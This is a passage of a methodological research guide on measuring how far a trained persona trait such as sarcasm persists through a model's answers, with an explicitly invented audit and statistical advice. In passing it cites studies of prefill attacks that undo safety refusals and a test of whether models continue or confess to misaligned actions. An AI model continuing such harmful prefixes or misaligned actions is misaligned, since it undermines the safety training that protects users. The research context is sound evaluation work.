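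The judge should score segments from all positions and models, along with the anchors, in one batch and in random order. If the judge's standard changes partway through, the change then adds noise at every position instead of a slope across positions. If scoring has to take several days, each day should include a random share of the segments from every position.

Removing labels is not enough to hide a segment's position and model from the judge, because phrases such as "to sum up" still reveal an ending. Deleting these phrases would change the text, so it is better to check whether the slope remains without the segments that contain them.

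Each segment needs its own call, so that the score for an opening can't influence the next one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise uses one call per criterion in its main runs to avoid halo effects. Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate calls lowered judges' accuracy by 3.0 points when the judges also had to explain their verdicts, but by only 0.2 points when they didn't. This favours asking for a score without an explanation. These results, like Sunkavalli's, concern different criteria for one text, so applying them to successive segments is an inference.

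A second judge from another provider should score the same texts. The two will probably differ in severity, so the useful comparison is between their slopes. If scoring everything twice costs too much, both judges can score a shared subset. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend that all raters score the same linking set when most texts get only one rating.

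Finally, people should score a sample, since two model judges may share a bias. The sample should be random within each position, not limited to texts on which the models disagree, because disagreement between models is a poor guide to where people would have difficulty. Cong and colleagues looked for summaries whose scores remained far from the fitted model's predictions. Such summaries were more common among model judges than among people for factual consistency (75% of cases against 51%), but less common for coherence (35% against 57%).

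Human raters need the same shuffling and hidden labels. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that as marking went on, some examiners of a 2002 American literature exam became more or less accurate and others changed how they used the scale. If the judge's scores fall by 13 points from openings to endings and the human scores fall by 5, the judge is probably stricter on endings.

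### What hiding the earlier text costs

Scoring segments in isolation works better for warmth than for irony, which often depends on the text before it. For example, "He sounds like a thoughtful neighbour" is ironic only after a paragraph about a man whose dog barks all night.

Hiding the earlier segments from the judge can make an answer that is equally ironic throughout seem to become less ironic. The first segment's score stays the same because nothing comes before it, but later segments lose the set-ups for their jokes. Showing the earlier segments brings back the halo effect, which tends to raise later scores after a sarcastic opening. For such answers, the two methods bias the slope in opposite directions.

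Plain sentences can give a rough estimate of the halo. The scores below are invented.

| Later sentence | Sarcasm score alone | Score after the sarcastic opening |
|---|---|---|
| "Most cities limit noise after 10 p.m." | 5 | 20 |
| "He sounds like a thoughtful neighbour." | 25 | 75 |

If human readers agree that the sentence about noise limits is not sarcastic even in context, its 15-point rise is halo. The second sentence rises by 50 points, so if halo affects both sentences about equally, about 35 of those points come from irony that the judge couldn't detect without the context. Halo may be stronger for ambiguous sentences than for factual ones, which would make 35 too high.

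A compromise is to replace the earlier text with a neutral summary. The judge then knows about the dog and can recognise the joke, but doesn't see the sarcastic wording of the opening. This works when the irony depends on facts, but not when it depends on a tone the answer has already set, such as exaggerated politeness. The summary then removes evidence the judge needs, so the full context has to stay.

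## Combining the measures into a reported result

A study that uses all these methods produces several curves, but most readers want one number. Reducing the curves to one number always discards some information, and the choice between two reasonable ways of doing it can determine whether a model looks deep or shallow. The audit below, including its figures, is invented to show how this happens.

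### An illustrative audit

A developer has trained a model to be sarcastic. A researcher gives the trained model and the original model the same 200 prompts, and both write 400-token answers. The researcher cuts each answer into eight segments of 50 tokens, and a judge scores every segment for sarcasm from 0 to 100.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
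| Trained model | 82 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 63 | 63 | 62 | 62 |
| Original model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gap | 62 | 50 | 46 | 44 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 42 |

Sampling continuations at each cut gives the decision profile. The first 50 tokens account for 44% of the variance in the final score, and the first 100 account for 56%.

For the recovery curve, both models continue plain openings of five lengths, and the judge scores the next 200 tokens.

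| Plain opening, in tokens | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery ratio | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the swap test, each model continues the other's first segment. Over the remaining seven segments, the original model averages 58 after the trained model's opening, compared with 64 for the trained model after its own opening. The trained model averages 40 after the original model's opening.

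The trained model still scores 42 points above the original in the last segment, so the trait reaches the end of the answer by the expression measure. It is shallow by the recovery measure, however, because 100 plain tokens remove three quarters of the effect of training. The swap test explains how both results can hold. The trained model scores about 44 points above the original over the last seven segments, and a sarcastic first segment alone raises the original model by 38 of those points. Context therefore accounts for about 86% of the later gap. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a reason to expect this, since it argues that safety training does not change a base model's ability to continue a long enough prefix.

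After a plain opening, the trained weights raise the score by 20 points, or 45% of the gap, so the 86% doesn't mean that they could supply only 14%. The 86% and 45% shares add up to more than 100% because a sarcastic opening and the trained weights can each produce some of the same sarcasm.

### Turning the curves into figures

| Summary figure | Calculation | Audit | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
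| Half-variance position | Token by which the decision profile adds up to 50% | 75 | How much the scores vary at all |
| Late-to-early ratio | Gap in the last two segments divided by the gap in the first two | 0.75 | Whether the fall is sudden or gradual |
| Recovery half-length | Length of opening at which the recovery ratio falls to 0.5 | About 38 tokens | Where the curve levels off |
| Drift area | Sum of each segment's fall below the first | 124 | When the fall happens |

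Reporting one half-variance position for several prompts requires a rule for combining them, and Young gives none. Suppose one prompt's scores have a variance of 400, and the first segment settles 80% of it. Another prompt's scores have a variance of 100, and the first segment settles 10%. Counting both prompts equally describes a typical prompt. The first segment then settles 45% on average, so the half-variance position comes after it. Counting each prompt in proportion to its variance describes where most of the variation arises. The first segment then settles 66%, so the position falls within it.

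The late-to-early ratio depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last segments gives 0.68 instead of 0.75, and using the trained model's raw scores instead of the gaps gives 0.82. The ratio also doesn't show that 12 points of the 20-point drop occur between the first and second segments.

The recovery half-length would be the same if the curve fell to zero instead of levelling off at 0.20, but only a model whose curve levels off keeps some sarcasm after a long plain opening. If the ratio never falls to 0.5, the result to report is "more than 200 tokens". A small part of the decline is due to position. In the models' own answers, the gap is 50.5 points over the first 200 tokens and 44 over tokens 101–300. A recovery ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a gap of 12.6 points, which is a fall of 37.9. Position explains 6.5 points of that fall, and the plain text explains the other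 31.4.

A model's measured recovery can also reflect its reaction to inserted text. Wang and colleagues built a related stress test from 500 transcripts of misaligned actions to see whether models would continue the actions or confess to them. They also measured how often models recognised the transcripts as inserted, because recognition affects the test's validity. A trait study can report this recognition rate beside its recovery curve.

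The drift area comes from *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), in which language models played clients in conversations, with personas assigned in a prompt. Luo and Laban asked each client three questions, about its values, how it copes with stress and its motivation, before the conversation and again at set turns. They put the later questions to a separate copy of the client so that the answers couldn't influence the dialogue. Drift was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one, which gives 0 when the embeddings point the same way. They calculated the area under each conversation's drift curve before averaging across conversations, so each conversation has its own figure and it is easy to measure how much conversations differ.

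Embedding distance has no direction, so it can't distinguish an answer that becomes more sarcastic from one that becomes less sarcastic. The audit uses judge scores, which avoid this problem. The falls below the first segment's score are 0, 12, 16, 18, 19, 19, 20 and 20, for a total area of 124, or 15.5 points per segment. A persona that scored 82 for the first four segments and 51 for the last four would have the same area, even though it fades only halfway through. The area also depends heavily on the first segment's score. If that score had been 70 instead of 82 and the rest of the answer had stayed the same, the area would be 40.

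A threshold gives the simplest figure but probably the least stable one. In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) used a cutoff of 0.7 to measure how far into an answer a model stays aligned with its task. A small Qwen model scored 0.85 at token 1, 0.72 at token 3, 0.58 at token 5 and 0.42 at token 10. Its depth is about 3 tokens at that cutoff, but would be about 2 at a cutoff of 0.8 and 7 or 8 at a cutoff of 0.5. In the audit, a cutoff of 75 would give a depth of 50 tokens, a cutoff of 65 would give 150, and a cutoff of 60 would include every segment.

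Results on refusals also show that a sum over positions can't substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the new training method roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens in all three models, but the success rate of prefill attacks fell unevenly, by 12.5 percentage points in the Llama model, 18.9 in Yi and 36.5 in Qwen.

For these reasons, no single figure should be reported alone as "the depth". The audit could read: "The sarcasm lasts to token 400 in the model's own answers, but a plain opening of about 38 tokens removes half the effect of training."

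### What each pattern of results supports

The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as even expression and good recovery. In the table, expression is even if the late-to-early ratio is at least 0.7, and recovery is good if at least half the effect survives 100 plain tokens. Activations agree with recovery if recovery is good and there is a late gap on identical plain text, or if recovery is poor and there is no such gap.

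| Expression | Recovery | Activations | Reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Good | Agree | The weights sustain the trait throughout | Longer openings, and openings with the opposite trait |
| Even | Good | Disagree | The trait returns, but this direction doesn't capture it | Rebuild the direction from the trained model |
| Even | Poor | Agree | The preceding text carries most of the trait | Swap test, then score the next message |
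| Even | Poor | Disagree | Training left a late internal change that doesn't control the wording | Steer at late positions only |
| Front-loaded | Good | Agree | The model can restore the trait but usually lets it fade | Check whether later topics leave less room for it |
| Front-loaded | Good | Disagree | The model may be starting a new answer after the prefill | Check that it finishes a broken-off sentence |
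| Front-loaded | Poor | Agree | Training mainly affects the opening | See whether the trait returns in the next message |
| Front-loaded | Poor | Disagree | The late gap may reflect something besides the trait | Compare directions for other traits |

The audit is classified as "even, with poor recovery". If the trained model's activations show no gap on plain text after token 100, the audit belongs in the third row. But its ratio of 0.75 is close to the cutoff, and the ratio based on the first and last segments, 0.68, would classify it as front-loaded, so the label has to be reported with the curves.

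A model's activations don't always match its behaviour. After a long programming session had shifted Qwen 3 32B away from its usual assistant character, Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back along the assistant axis. Stronger pushes restored the projection, but the judge's score for sounding like the assistant fell by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They didn't check whether the pushes damaged the model's fluency, which might also have lowered the score. For refusals, *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a simple classifier could detect harmfulness from a model's activations long after the model had stopped refusing.

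### How certain the figures are

The audit has 80,000 tokens and 1,600 segment scores from the trained model, but they come from only 200 prompts. Segments of one answer share a question and an opening, so they aren't independent evidence. Suppose the average gap for each prompt has a standard deviation of 14 points across prompts. The standard error of the overall average is then 14 / √200, or about 1 point. If the scores within an answer all rise and fall together, treating the segments as independent gives a standard error of 0.35 points, which makes the confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

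The bootstrap avoids this by resampling prompts:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep everything that belongs to each prompt, including both models' answers, all the segments and all the continuations.
3. Recalculate every summary figure.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If a recovery curve never reaches 0.5 in one of these samples, its half-length counts as longer than the longest opening tested.

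What is resampled determines what the interval covers. When Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on one programming session, they resampled positions within that session, so the intervals don't measure how results would differ in other sessions. For their collection of 57 sessions, they resampled whole sessions.

They also found that small samples can mislead two judges at once. With five questions asked once each, both judges rated DeepSeek V3 as sounding more like an assistant after the real session than after filler, by 1.00 point. With 125 answers in each condition, both rated it as sounding less like an assistant after the real session, by 0.44 and 0.54 points. Empty replies from the hosting service had contributed to the first result. The judges' agreement did not guard against this error because both had scored the same few answers.

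Testing many positions makes false alarms more likely. If the researcher compares each of the seven later segments with the first at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 7, the next with 0.05 / 6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It remains valid when the tests are related, as tests on neighbouring segments are. Alternatively, the researcher can name one main comparison in advance, such as the last two segments against the first two, and call the rest exploratory.

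A claim of "no decline" needs an equivalence test. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small study can miss a large decline. Before scoring, the researcher has to choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest decline that would still be too small to matter. Human readers can help set it. For example, if they can't reliably detect a difference of 5 points, the margin could be 5 points.

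Between segments 4 and 8 of the audit, the trained model's score falls by 2 points. If this fall varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 14, its 90% interval is 0.4 to 3.6 points. A 90% interval corresponds to testing each end at 5%. The whole interval is below the 5-point margin, so the researcher can say that any decline is smaller than the margin, though it probably isn't zero. With only 12 prompts, the interval would run from a rise of 4.7 points to a fall of 8.7, which is too wide to show either a decline or the absence of one. The 20-point fall from the first segment to the last is far outside the margin, so "no decline" can describe only the later part of the answer.

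The margin should be small compared with the effect itself. Ding and colleagues used a margin of ±0.08 points to test whether the shift in character changes when software condenses a long session. The change was −0.03, and its interval, from −0.074 to +0.019, fell within the margin. But the average shift across the sessions was only 0.165 points, so a margin about half that size allows a fairly large relative change. In the audit, the 5-point margin is about a ninth of the later gap.

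All these intervals describe one trained model on new prompts. Training the same model again can give a different result. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports three standard training runs of a Qwen model that differed only in random seed. Across those runs, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points. Models from the same developer can also differ, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did in tests by Ding and colleagues. A general claim about character training therefore needs several traits, several base models and repeated training runs, however many prompts are used.

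### Comparing a trait with refusal

Sarcasm scores and refusal rates have different units, but a researcher can express both as shares of the effect of training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a refusal opening alone removed between 76% and 97% of the difference in harmful answers between the Llama base model and its safety-trained version, depending on the phrase. The 86% for the sarcastic persona falls within this range. But the refusal openings were only a few words long and the persona's was 50 tokens, so the researcher should repeat the swap test with openings of equal length before calling the two results similar.

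The recovery ratio works the same way. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers 70% of the time with no prefix and 80% of the time after a harmful prefix, while the trained model gives them 0% and 50% of the time. The gap between the models falls from 70 points without the prefix to 30 with it, so the ratio is 30/70, or 0.43.

One weakness of the shared scale is that the same ratio can describe different behavior. A ratio of 0.5 for refusals usually means that the trained model still refuses in some answers but not others. For sarcasm, it could also mean that every answer is half as sarcastic. Plotting the distribution of scores distinguishes these cases.

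The scoring also differs. *Any-Depth Alignment* counts a refusal if any of a set of phrases appears in the 50 tokens after the prefill. No list of phrases identifies sarcasm, and a joke may take more than 50 tokens. Scoring the trait over 200 tokens and refusal over 50 gives the trait more tokens in which to return.

Equal amounts of training can also produce unequal ratios. Young shows that a training method that penalises a model for failing to recover adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery at late positions. If that amount is 3, a recovery probability of 2% rises to 29%, and one of 30% rises to 90%. A base model might rarely abandon a harmful answer but quite often make a joke after a plain paragraph, so the same training would seem to affect humour much more. Comparing changes in log-odds removes this problem for yes-or-no outcomes, but treating sarcasm as one would require an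 arbitrary cutoff.

The depth of refusal also varies. The decision can come later in the answer, as in *ShallowDefend*, and models trained to recover can keep refusing after much longer harmful openings than ordinary models can. "Shallower than refusal" therefore means little unless the report names the refusing model and its training. Even then, the two results call for different judgements, because a model ought to break off a harmful answer but may reasonably continue a plain one.

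### What a report must state

- The models, the trait, the training method and the number of training runs.
- The prompts, the sampling settings, and how many answers reach each segment.
- The judge's version and exact question, its scores on the anchor texts, and the results from a second judge.
- Both models' scores at every position, in points, before any ratios.
- The source, style and lengths of the openings in the recovery test, and all four scores from the swap test.
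- The text on which the researcher measured divergence or activations.
- The definition of each summary figure, with any cutoffs, the main comparison and the equivalence margin, and whether the researcher fixed them in advance.
- An interval for each figure, what the researcher resampled to get it, and the correction for testing several positions.
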